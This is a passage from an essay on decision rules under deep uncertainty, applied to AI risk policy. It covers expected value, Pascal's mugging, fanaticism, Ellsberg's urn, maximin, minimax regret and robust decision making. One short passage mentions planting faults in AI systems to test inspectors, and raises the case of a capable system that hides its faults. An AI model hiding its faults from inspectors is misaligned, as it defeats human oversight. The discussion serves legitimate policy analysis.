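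Chalmers's argument does not support that kind of inevitability. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and he lists a decision to prevent the research as one defeater. Someone can accept all of his premises and still think that people should stop the research or will stop it.

A government can pay for independent tests of AI systems, or plan for sudden unemployment, while thinking that a singularity is unlikely, just as a walker can pack a raincoat for a 30 per cent chance of rain without believing that it will rain. The government would need to be much more confident to justify a step that is hard to reverse and harmful if the forecast is wrong, such as closing its medical schools because it expects machines to replace doctors soon.

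## Acting on rough probabilities

Many people who worry about transformative technology accept that their forecasts are weak, but think that a weak forecast can justify action when enough is at stake. Their usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and adds the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

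Suppose a safety programme costs £1 billion and may avert a loss of £1,000 billion. If p is the chance that it does so, its net expected value in billions of pounds is 1,000p − 1. The programme is worth buying if p is above 0.1 per cent.

Supporters of the rule add that nobody can avoid the question by refusing to give a probability. A government either pays for the programme or does not, and if it follows the rule and declines, it is acting as if p were below 0.1 per cent. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani recounts an exchange in which Max Daniel argued similarly that people have to quantify their uncertainty about AI, because an accurate forecast of the climate in 2100 is not much use if an AI with the wrong goals kills everyone in 2050.

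But neither refusing to pay nor preferring one bet on fusion power to another proves that someone has an exact probability in mind.

### A range instead of a number

Suppose that the government's advisers cannot agree on one value of p, and that the evidence fits anything from 0.01 per cent to 5 per cent. Philosophers call this state of belief an *imprecise credence*, and represent it by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The programme's net value then lies between

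1,000 × 0.0001 − 1 = −0.9 and 1,000 × 0.05 − 1 = 49.

The programme wastes a little money at one end of the range and is a bargain at the other, so the expected-value rule alone is not enough to decide whether to fund it.

An obvious response is to use the middle of the range, which can be calculated in more than one way. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 2.5 per cent, which gives a net value of 24. The geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the bottom of the range as it is smaller than the top, is about 0.22 per cent and gives a net value of 1.2. If the advisers lowered the bottom of the range to 0.001 per cent, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.07 per cent and the programme would fail. Using either middle therefore means choosing a precise probability without any additional evidence for it.

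A more permissive rule, known as maximality, lets a person choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in her range. Under this rule the government may buy the programme or decline it. The rule does settle some cases. A programme that costs 0.05 and does the same job is worth buying even at 0.01 per cent, and one that costs 60 is not worth buying even at 5 per cent. Rough probabilities can therefore justify cheap precautions and rule out very expensive ones, while leaving a wide area between them where reasonable people may differ. (Some theorists look instead for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across the whole range.)

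The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise credences lead people to turn down guaranteed gains. Suppose a woman's credence in some claim runs from 10 to 80 per cent. One bet costs her £10 if the claim is true and pays £15 if it is false. Its expected value is £12.50 at one end of her range and −£5 at the other, so she may refuse it. A second bet pays £15 if the claim is true and costs £10 if it is false, and she may refuse that too. Yet anyone who takes both bets gains £5 whatever happens. The natural reply is that she should consider the bets together if she knows she will be offered both. This works for two bets, but it is harder to apply to a government that makes its decisions one at a time over thirty years.

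### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugger

The expected-value rule causes more trouble when the stakes have no limit. In the 17th century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because eternal happiness is worth infinitely more than anything they would give up. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so on this argument it doesn't matter how unlikely God's existence is. Critics reply that some other god might reward doubters with eternal happiness. Both options then have infinite expected value, and the rule cannot rank them.

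Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which develops an idea of Yudkowsky's, uses only finite stakes. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to reward him tomorrow. If Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), the mugger can promise him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is then 1,000 days, so by the expected-value rule Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal lowers his probability, the mugger can raise the offer.

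Pascal's best defence is to let his credence depend on the offer. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, so larger promises deserve less trust. If Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver n days is k/n², where k is a constant, the expected gain is

n × k/n² = k/n

and a bigger promise makes the deal worse. This is a sensible way to treat strangers who name their own numbers. But the laws of probability do not require credences to fall this fast, and the defence is less convincing when the large number comes from somewhere other than a promise, such as an estimate of how many people the Sun's energy could support.

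Riley Harris gives a more realistic case in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*. A donor with £1,500 can pay for mosquito nets, which will very likely save a life, or support a project to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The project's staff admit that it is probably physically impossible, but the benefit if it worked would be so large that the project has the higher expected value. *Fanaticism* is philosophers' name for the view that she should choose such a project, however small its chance of success.

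### What it costs to ignore small chances

The donor could ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks.

In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving her 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

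She has three options, and Beckstead and Thomas find a problem with each. She can be *reckless* and accept every swap. She can be *timid* and refuse one of them, in which case no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny loss of probability. Or she can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is a form of timidity. If the threshold is one in 100,000, saving one life with a probability just above it counts for more than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Thresholds also go wrong when small chances add up. A government that ignored one-in-a-million chances would reject each of 10,000 safety checks that cut the risk of a disaster by one in a million, although together they would cut it by 1 percentage point.

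Another way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy years or more lives add almost nothing. How close the world is to the limit then depends on everything good that has ever happened in it. Whether it matters much to help poor people today could depend on how well life went in distant galaxies or, in an example from *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020), on events in ancient Egypt. Extra caution of the kind Buchak allows does not help, because even if one squares every probability, a large enough prize makes up for the reduction.

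Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person who prefers infinite happiness to any finite amount must prefer even the smallest chance of it to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's wager. She must also accept strange results about gambles with no highest prize. For example, in the coin game whose expected winnings are infinite, she values the gamble above every amount it could pay, so whatever she wins, she will wish she could swap it for another play.

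Wilkinson concludes that the fanatic has the better case. Christian Tarsney is more cautious in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, arguing that a general ban on fanatical choices conflicts with principles that are very hard to give up, such as the principle that any outcome could be made better or worse. But proving that people *must* be fanatical requires more disputable premises, so he suggests that neither attitude is compulsory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). He treats decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when it gives bad results, just as they managed without it for most of history.

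Schwitzgebel's answer is respectable, though it would be more useful if he could say at what point expected values become unreliable. Anyone who accepts it can still use them for a 5 per cent chance and distrust them for one in 10²⁰. The devil states his odds exactly, so the problem does not come from the limits of forecasting and would remain if people could calculate every probability perfectly.

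### When even the sign is unknown

The safety programme was a simple case because it could only help or do nothing. Suppose it might also cause the disaster, for instance by slowing down careful developers and letting careless ones overtake them. If q is the chance of that, the net value is

1,000 × (p − q) − 1.

If p and q could each be anywhere between 0.01 and 5 per cent, the result lies between about −51 and +49. The advisers then do not know whether the programme does good or harm, and making it cheaper would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

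The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two versions of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). In the first, a man who helps a stranger across the road slightly delays some drivers, which may change when they conceive children and therefore who is born. One of those children could become a tyrant, or prevent one. But the man has no more reason to expect a tyrant if he helps than if he walks past, so the possibilities cancel in expectation and he can ignore them. In the second, which Greaves calls *complex* cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides. Saving children from malaria may change the size of a country's population, which could raise or lower its income, harm its environment or improve its politics. These effects may matter far more than the lives saved directly, and nobody has grounds for assuming that they balance.

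Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) combines complex cluelessness with imprecise credences. Suppose a gift to a malaria charity does 10 units of good directly, and its expected long-run effect could be anything from −500 to +800 units, for a total between −490 and +810. A donor may compare this with a gift to a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Neither gift is better at every probability in her range, so maximality permits either. Most people find this hard to believe, and some take it as a reason to reject maximality or to leave very distant effects out of the comparison. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore thought that nobody who reasoned sensibly about consequences would be guided by forecasts beyond a few centuries.

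Even a practical limit on prediction can leave us clueless about whether an action's effects will be good or bad, because we may not know enough now to tell. A principled limit would make that cluelessness permanent. If the long-run effects of a law depend mainly on discoveries that nobody has made, more research on the law will not reveal whether it does good. If they depend on known things, such as how families respond when more of their children survive, research can narrow the range of possible effects, and demographers have already done some of this research.

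### How fast does influence fade?

Even a known benefit may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks how quickly people's influence on the future must fade for the size of that future to stop mattering. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health care in poor countries, such as vitamin A for children, which gives about 10,000 years of healthy life. He counts this as one unit. The other is research that makes human extinction less likely, for which he counts only the benefits more than 1,000 years from now.

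Tarsney first estimates p, the chance that the research makes the difference between survival and extinction. He supposes that if all humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the test hard for longtermists.

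The benefit lasts only until some later event makes the research irrelevant. A war might destroy the civilisation the research saved, or, if people had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to replace them. If such events occur at a rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

In one of his models people stay on Earth, which produces a constant value of v units a year until the planet becomes uninhabitable after T years. The expected value of the research is

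p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

which is close to pv/r unless r is very small. With v at 600,000 and T at 500 million years, the research beats vitamin A only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one such event every 80 million years. That is a lot to ask of any civilisation.

In his other model, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy, and so the value they produce, grows roughly as t³. Without an end date,

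∫₀^∞ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

so making the events ten times rarer multiplies the value by up to 10,000. The research now wins if r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. The exponential fading always overtakes the growth in the end, but if r is small, an enormous amount of value can accumulate first.

| Chance of such an event each year | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if they settle other stars |
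|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that this ignorance helps the longtermist. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that people will settle other stars, and, if they do, one in a thousand that r is one in a million or lower. The research is still worth at least

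0.001 × 0.001 × 47 million = 47 units.

But almost all of that value depends on both assumptions being true and the research making the difference, and the probability of all this is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection from unpredictability if people are willing to act on such small probabilities, and may not survive otherwise. With a more hopeful p of 10⁻¹⁰, and a future Earth that produces a hundred times as much value a year, the research comes out ahead even in the model without space travel, as long as r is below 0.6 per cent a year. The dispute is therefore mostly about the inputs. Tarsney reports that one reviewer might have put the chances of his more ambitious space scenarios as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

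The models work the same way whatever makes influence fade. If unforeseeable discoveries keep upsetting earlier plans, as Popper's argument suggests they will, that is a reason to choose a high r for attempts to shape laws or values. Such discoveries matter less for extinction, because no people would be left to make them.

### Invented numbers beside measured ones

A gap between one reader's one in a million and another's 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ suggests that neither figure measures anything. Masrani and Ben Chugg, another critic of longtermism, object to putting such figures in the same calculation as results from medical trials. They had in mind an example by Greaves and William MacAskill, who supposed that at least a quadrillion people will live in the future and that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. The expected gain is

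10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10¹⁰ lives

or 100,000 lives for every $10,000. By Tarsney's figure of about $3,000 a life, the same $10,000 spent on vitamin A saves about three. Somebody who thinks the grants are a thousand times less effective still gets 100 lives, so the invented number wins anyway. If it ever lost, a supporter could assume a larger future population.

In the discussion that followed, Daniel took Masrani's main point to be that people could assign probabilities to possible futures in many ways, with no good reason to choose one over another. He replied that a company head or a minister planning a health service cannot do the full calculation either, but that they use simplified models and judgement, and nobody calls their efforts meaningless.

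The comparison holds only for some probabilities. People can check a minister's forecasts when they come due. To be 95 per cent confident that an event's probability is below p, one needs to see about 3/p independent cases in which it does not happen. That is 60 cases for 5 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. For one in ten billion it is 30 billion cases, more than anyone will ever collect about civilisations. A forecaster's record can therefore support a claim of 5 per cent but could never distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻¹².

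One can also put both kinds of number into one calculation without treating them as equally reliable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that donors should combine each estimate with what they know about charities in general, and give less weight to estimates with larger errors. Suppose that programmes of some kind usually achieve about 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1. A trial of one programme gives an estimate of 3, with a standard error of 0.5. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, the best combined estimate weights each figure by one over its variance:

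(1 × 1 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 2.6.

Now suppose somebody guesses 100 for another programme, with a standard error of 100. The weight on the guess is 0.0001, so the combined estimate is about 1.01. The guess is more than thirty times the trial's result but raises the estimate by only 1 per cent.

This is a good reply to Masrani and Chugg because it keeps their distinction and still gives the guess some weight. The reply depends on programmes a hundred times better than usual being extremely rare. If a few do exist, a large guess deserves more weight, so a donor has to judge how common they are.

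Masrani links the objection to Popper and thinks these numbers will always be inventions. Even without that claim, there is reason enough to distrust the figure, because nobody today has data on how much a grant reduces the chance of extinction. If the limit is practical rather than principled, critics should expect the objection to weaken as evidence comes in.

### Where forecasts of transformative AI fall

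The size of a probability is separate from how well supported it is. A ticket in the British national lottery has about a one in 45 million chance of winning the jackpot, which anyone can calculate by counting combinations. Laplace's rule gives a moderate 13 per cent chance of hearing from another civilisation within ten years, but almost nothing supports that figure. The probability that the mugger will keep his promise is both tiny and unsupported.

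The arrival of transformative AI is now very different from the mugger's promise. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of a very demanding form of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The experts may be very wrong, but they can use measured trends, and recent AI results have come sooner than most forecasters expected.

A government deciding about a safety programme needs more than the chance that AI arrives. It also needs the chance that AI then causes a disaster, and the chance that the programme would prevent it. Suppose these are 20, 5 and 10 per cent. Then

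p = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001

which is exactly the point where a programme that costs 1 to avert a loss of 1,000 breaks even. If the programme has only a 1 per cent chance of working, p falls to 0.01 per cent, the bottom of the advisers' range. Figures of 50, 20 and 50 per cent would put it at the top.

The evidence gets weaker along this chain. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, the median answers to questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control ranged from 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The respondents know the field but have no record of forecasting such events. Often nobody has surveyed experts about the effect of a particular programme, and the only guide is the hopes of those who run it. Advocates who cite the evidence that AI is coming soon as if it supported the whole product make the other estimates seem better supported than they are.

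The case for acting can also rest on the people alive now, who number a little over 8 billion. A programme that reduced by one in a million the chance of their all being killed would save 8,000 of them in expectation, which would be worth $24 million at $3,000 a life. This calculation does not depend on estimates of future populations or space travel, so Tarsney's question about fading influence does not arise. But the one-in-a-million figure is still a guess, and the programme could increase the risk instead.

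Researchers can test part of that guess by planting a hundred faults in existing AI systems and counting how many inspectors find. If the inspectors find 60, a government has a measured detection rate for one step of the chain, but not for a more capable system that is trying to hide its faults.

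## Choosing policies when probabilities cannot be trusted

A measured detection rate would fix one number in that chain of estimates, but a government may have to choose a policy while the others are still guesses. Economists and statisticians have devised decision rules for this situation, and some of these rules use no probabilities.

### Knight's distinction

Most of this work starts from a distinction in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer can estimate from its records roughly how many houses out of 100,000 will burn down in a year. A firm launching a product unlike any other has no similar cases to count, because its situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique".

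Knight wanted to explain why some businesses make a profit despite competition. A winemaker who loses about the same share of bottles every year can add the loss to his prices, but his rivals can do the same, so this risk earns him nothing extra. Knight thought profit comes from judgments about things nobody can measure.

A singularity would be an extreme case of Knight's uncertainty, because there is no large group of similar events to average over. Knight also wrote that some events are "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgment.

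However, he weakened the distinction by conceding that, in a single case, people act the same way whether or not they can measure the uncertainty. They turn their opinion into something like "three chances in ten" and act on it as they would on any other odds. If he is right, advisers who cannot agree on a probability should settle on a best guess and calculate expected values as usual.

### Ellsberg's urn

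The economist Daniel Ellsberg thought that many sensible people do not behave like this. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People bet on one ball drawn at random, choosing first between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
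| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no set of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. If she wants the best chance of winning, preferring A to B means r > b. Preferring D to C means b + y > r + y, so b > r.

The chances of winning are known for both A and D, one third for A and two thirds for D. The chances in the other two bets are unknown, and Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*. It is high when a person's information about the chances is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. A person can think black is as likely as red and still not want to rely on that estimate.

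Ellsberg mostly asked people what they would do in hypothetical cases. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson said they would choose consistently, but the statistician L. J. Savage made choices that violated his own axioms of rational choice when Ellsberg tested him. Many later experiments with real bets have found the same violations.

That people behave this way does not show that they should. Take a different urn, which holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather bet on an urn that they know to be half red and half black. But if someone may choose the colour she bets on, she can toss a coin to decide. If k of the 100 balls are red, her chance of winning is

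½ × k/100 + ½ × (100 − k)/100 = ½

whatever k is, so the unknown urn is as good as the known one. The trick requires two bets that are mirror images of each other, which real policies seldom are.

Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits the common choices. A person scores each option by taking a weighted average of its expected value under her best estimate of the probabilities and its lowest expected value under any probabilities she considers reasonable. With equal weights and a best estimate of 30 black balls, A scores 33 and B 17, while C scores 50 and D 67. Someone who uses this rule acts as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than she thinks it is.

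### Three policies and three futures

The table below gives invented payoffs for three policies towards advanced AI. The futures describe whether AI would plateau, improve gradually or improve explosively if people kept developing it. "Prepare and adapt" means continuing development while paying for independent tests, better security and emergency plans, and slowing down if warning signs appear.

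| Policy (invented payoffs) | Plateau | Gradual | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 10 | 10 | −40 |
| Prepare and adapt | 8 | 9 | −5 |
| Halt | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad. The three policies' worst results are −40, −5 and 0, so maximin picks halting. It uses no other numbers in the table. If preparing led to a loss of only 0.01 in an explosion, maximin would still pick halting, giving up 6 units in a plateau and 8 in gradual progress to avoid that loss.

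The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, has argued that maximin is reasonable only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces unacceptable results under the other options. A government that values medicines and higher incomes from AI does not meet the second condition. A government that believes every alternative to halting AI development risks human extinction might think it does.

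*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed, compares each policy with the one that would have been best in the same future. The regret of a policy j in a future f is

regret(j, f) = (best payoff available in f) − (payoff of j in f).

The best payoffs in the three futures are 10, 10 and 0, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Plateau | Gradual | Explosive | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
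| Prepare and adapt | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Halt | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The rule picks the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, which is preparing. Unlike maximin, it counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

Expected value can also settle the choice without a precise forecast. Let q be the chance that the explosive future is the true one, and split the rest evenly between the other two. The expected values are

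- press on: 10 − 50q
- prepare and adapt: 8.5 − 13.5q
- halt: 1.5 − 1.5q.

Preparing is the best policy if q, the probability of an explosion, is between about 4 and 58 per cent. An adviser who puts q at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can therefore both recommend preparing. This range assumes that the remaining probability is split evenly between plateau and gradual progress, but the split hardly matters. Preparing is still best for any q from about 5.5 to 54 per cent, however the remainder is divided.

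Below that range, Ellsberg's rule can change the choice. Suppose the government's best estimate of q is 3 per cent, but it considers anything up to 10 per cent reasonable. At 3 per cent, pressing on has a slightly higher expected value than preparing, 8.5 against 8.1. If the government gives equal weight to the best estimate and the worst case, it acts as if q were 6.5 per cent, and preparing then has the higher expected value, 7.6 against 6.75.

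### A choice that depends on rejected options

Minimax regret has the fault, which expected value does not, that adding a policy nobody will choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose we add a fourth policy, a crash programme of defences that are useful only in an explosion, with payoffs of −5, −5 and 10. The best available payoff in an explosion rises from 0 to 10, so every other policy's regret there rises by 10. The greatest regrets become 50 for pressing on, 15 for preparing, 10 for halting and 15 for the crash programme. The rule now picks halting instead of preparing, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

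An official who wanted a halt could therefore get one by adding a bad proposal to the agenda. Savage knew the rule had such faults. He pointed out that when a group uses it, one member's view can count for as much as a view held by all the others, and that members can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take each possibility. He recommended it only as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities but sure that some option's greatest loss is acceptably small.

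### Robust decision making

Real policy choices involve far more than three possible futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a way to use regret on problems of realistic size. (This Popper is Steven, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, not Karl.) They designed the method for *deep uncertainty*, in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be.

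In 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One correctly expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmissions. Another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Some of the commentators turned out to be reasonably accurate, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones.

Instead of choosing the most plausible forecast, Lempert and colleagues look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across as many of the forecasts as possible. The method, *robust decision making*, goes roughly as follows:

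1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways these might affect each other, and the measures by which each party would judge the result.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one policy with one possible future.
3. The computer calculates the regret of each policy in each future, separately for each party's measure of success.
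4. The analysts pick a candidate whose regret is small in most futures, by most measures.
5. The computer searches for futures in which the candidate fails.
6. The analysts change the policy to deal with those failures, or decide that the failures are too implausible to matter, and search again.
7. When they can improve the policy no further, they report the futures in which it still does badly.

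Analysts can bring in probabilities at the end. They work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another policy to be better, and leave decision-makers to judge whether those futures are that likely. The range from 4 to 58 per cent in the invented example comes from a small version of that calculation.

The analysis uses a computer because people are bad at following long chains of consequences. Lempert and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually contain at most three main variables and six changes from one situation to the next. Computers can follow much longer chains without favouring a particular policy, but people are better at thinking of new policies and suggesting surprises for the computer to test.

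The method can also measure regret as a share of the best available result. A $100 shortfall is serious when the best result was $200 and trivial when it was $1,000,000. The choice of measure can affect which policy looks robust, so analysts need to report which they used.

The book applies the method to economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. No fixed policy did acceptably well in every future, whether it kept to the present course, sped up environmental improvement slightly or made a crash effort. The best candidate, called "safety valve", set an environmental target but relaxed it if meeting it cost too much, and it still did badly in some futures.

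A robust policy is often adaptive. For example, a firm that tries a product in one city and then expands or withdraws depending on sales does not need to predict those sales in advance. In the planning method that Lempert and colleagues describe, an adaptive plan has three parts: actions to shape the future, hedges against bad outcomes, and *signposts*, which are observations that indicate a need to change course. They also warn that officials can use "we will adapt" as an excuse to put off a hard choice.

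Ten years later, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) still presented the method as an alternative to planning around a single best estimate. That is its main advantage over the usual expected-value calculation when experts disagree. But somebody still has to decide which failures are "too implausible to matter", and this rough probability judgment can go wrong in the same way as ignoring every chance below a threshold.

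### Futures missing from the list

Each of these rules requires a list of futures. Kauffman denies that anyone could complete such a list for the economy, and Popper's argument implies that nobody can describe futures that depend on ideas people have not had yet. If they are right, a policy that passes tests in a million scenarios may still fail in a future that no one thought to include, since scenarios built from the same few assumptions can all leave out the same thing.

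Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts can't foresee everything. They advise making the scenarios as varied as possible and including doubtful ones, because omitting a possible future does more damage than including an impossible one, which people can remove later. They hope the set will contain something close enough to the real future for choosing a policy.

This hope is more reasonable than it may sound, because a policy's success does not depend on every detail of the future. A hospital with a spare generator can cope with a power cut caused by a storm, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of. Its managers need to have listed only "no electricity for two days", a coarse description that covers many causes they did not list. Similarly, a government that can quickly detect a new disease and make vaccines does not need to know where the disease will come from.

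The reply fails when the surprise affects something that nobody thought needed protecting. In the example of the cactus-eating moth, a conservationist who had never considered harm to native plants would not have planned to watch them. General reserves of money, skilled staff and time help with these surprises too, but less reliably than a plan helps with a known type of failure. The principled argument therefore leaves these rules usable, but it means that no one can guarantee a robust policy will remain robust.

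AI presents a further difficulty. The study of growth and the environment used a simple model of how population, output and pollution affect one another. Nobody has an equally established model of how better AI systems would affect science, employment or war. Analysts can try several models, but the results cover only the kinds of relationship those models include.

### Judgments inside the payoffs

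A rule that needs no probabilities still needs payoffs, and these can contain a hidden forecast. In the invented table, preparing leads to a loss of only 5 in an explosion, which assumes that tests and emergency plans would work against machines that are improving very fast. Someone who expects them mostly to fail might enter −15. Halting would then be the minimax-regret choice, because its greatest regret would be 9, compared with 15 for preparing. The range of probabilities in which preparing has the highest expected value would shrink to between about 6 and 32 per cent.

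An optimist who thinks that an explosion would quickly cure most diseases might replace the −40 for pressing on with +40, which would make pressing on the best policy in every future. None of the rules can show that she is wrong. The −40 depends on a forecast that an uncontrolled explosion would be a disaster, and that forecast needs its own evidence.

It is still useful to separate judgments about how likely an explosion is from judgments about how well preparation works. People who argue about whether to halt AI development often seem to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. With these payoffs, the choice is the same across a wide range of probabilities of an explosion, but a different estimate of how well preparation works could easily reverse it. Research on whether safeguards work would then be more useful than another survey about dates.

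### Precaution on both sides

The *precautionary principle* turns some of this reasoning into a rule for governments. Under the mild form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger forms forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. They resemble maximin because they put avoiding a possible disaster ahead of gaining ordinary benefits.

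Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself because every option carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from unknown side effects, but other patients may die without it. The principle therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. He thinks people miss the contradiction because they pay attention to some risks and overlook others.

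The invented table shows how this happens if we add a fourth future, in which a terrible pandemic breaks out that only advanced AI could help to stop. If the payoffs in that future are −5 for pressing on, −10 for preparing and −60 for halting, the worst results across all four futures become −40, −10 and −60, and maximin now recommends preparing instead of halting. Anyone who wants maximin to support a particular policy can try to think of a worse disaster that might follow from each of the others.

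Sunstein's argument counts against using the precautionary principle as a complete rule, but not against precaution in general. He supports special precautions against catastrophes, as long as people also consider the risks those precautions create. His objection also doesn't apply to the mild Rio version, because "cost-effective" already requires some comparison. That version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, as any sensible rule in this section would.

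### Arguments from mere possibility

People can always think of another disaster, so decision-makers need some way to tell which ones deserve attention. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls an argument that rests only on "this might happen" a *mere possibility argument*. His paper *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* examined such arguments in the debate about nanotechnology, where both supporters and opponents relied on them. His later paper *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) proposes five steps for assessing them.

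The assessment begins with a search for possibilities with conflicting implications, so that nobody considers only the first one raised. Scientists then try to make each possibility more specific or refute it. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them.

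Hansson next applies two tests of symmetry. The first is whether the same action might just as plausibly have the opposite effect, and the second is whether the same effect might just as plausibly follow from not acting. Suppose someone argues that an advanced AI might discover a new kind of weapon that destroys civilisation. The AI might equally discover a defence against such a weapon, and people might discover the weapon without AI. If no evidence makes one of these more plausible than another, the mere possibility that AI would discover the weapon is not a reason for or against developing it.

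This resembles Greaves's case of the man who helps a stranger across the road. Hansson's tests show what would break the symmetry. If destructive technologies were usually easier to develop than defences, or if AI made discoveries much faster than people could respond, the argument would rest on more than a possibility.

For possibilities that pass, Hansson considers how novel the technology is, whether its effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. A self-copying program on the internet scores high on all three criteria, while a new kind of bridge scores low. This is a reason to take the program more seriously, although the criteria do not produce a probability.

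The last step, *hypothetical retrospection*, is to look for a course of action that people will be able to defend afterwards. This differs from minimax regret, which compares a policy with the choice that someone with perfect foresight would have made. A driver injured by his seat belt in a freak accident has regret in the minimax sense, because he would have done better without it, but he can still defend wearing it, given what he knew at the time.

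### AI policy before the evidence is in

Writers on AI policy rarely name a decision rule, but it is often clear which one their arguments rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report says that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply, much like the three futures in the table.

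The report does not recommend particular policies, so it does not carry a decision rule through to a choice. Its framing is closest to minimax regret because it considers the harm from unnecessary action as well as the harm from delay, whereas maximin would consider only the worse of the two.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They also think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly supported to guide policy. But they accept that they may be wrong about the pace, and ask which policies would help whether change is slow or fast.

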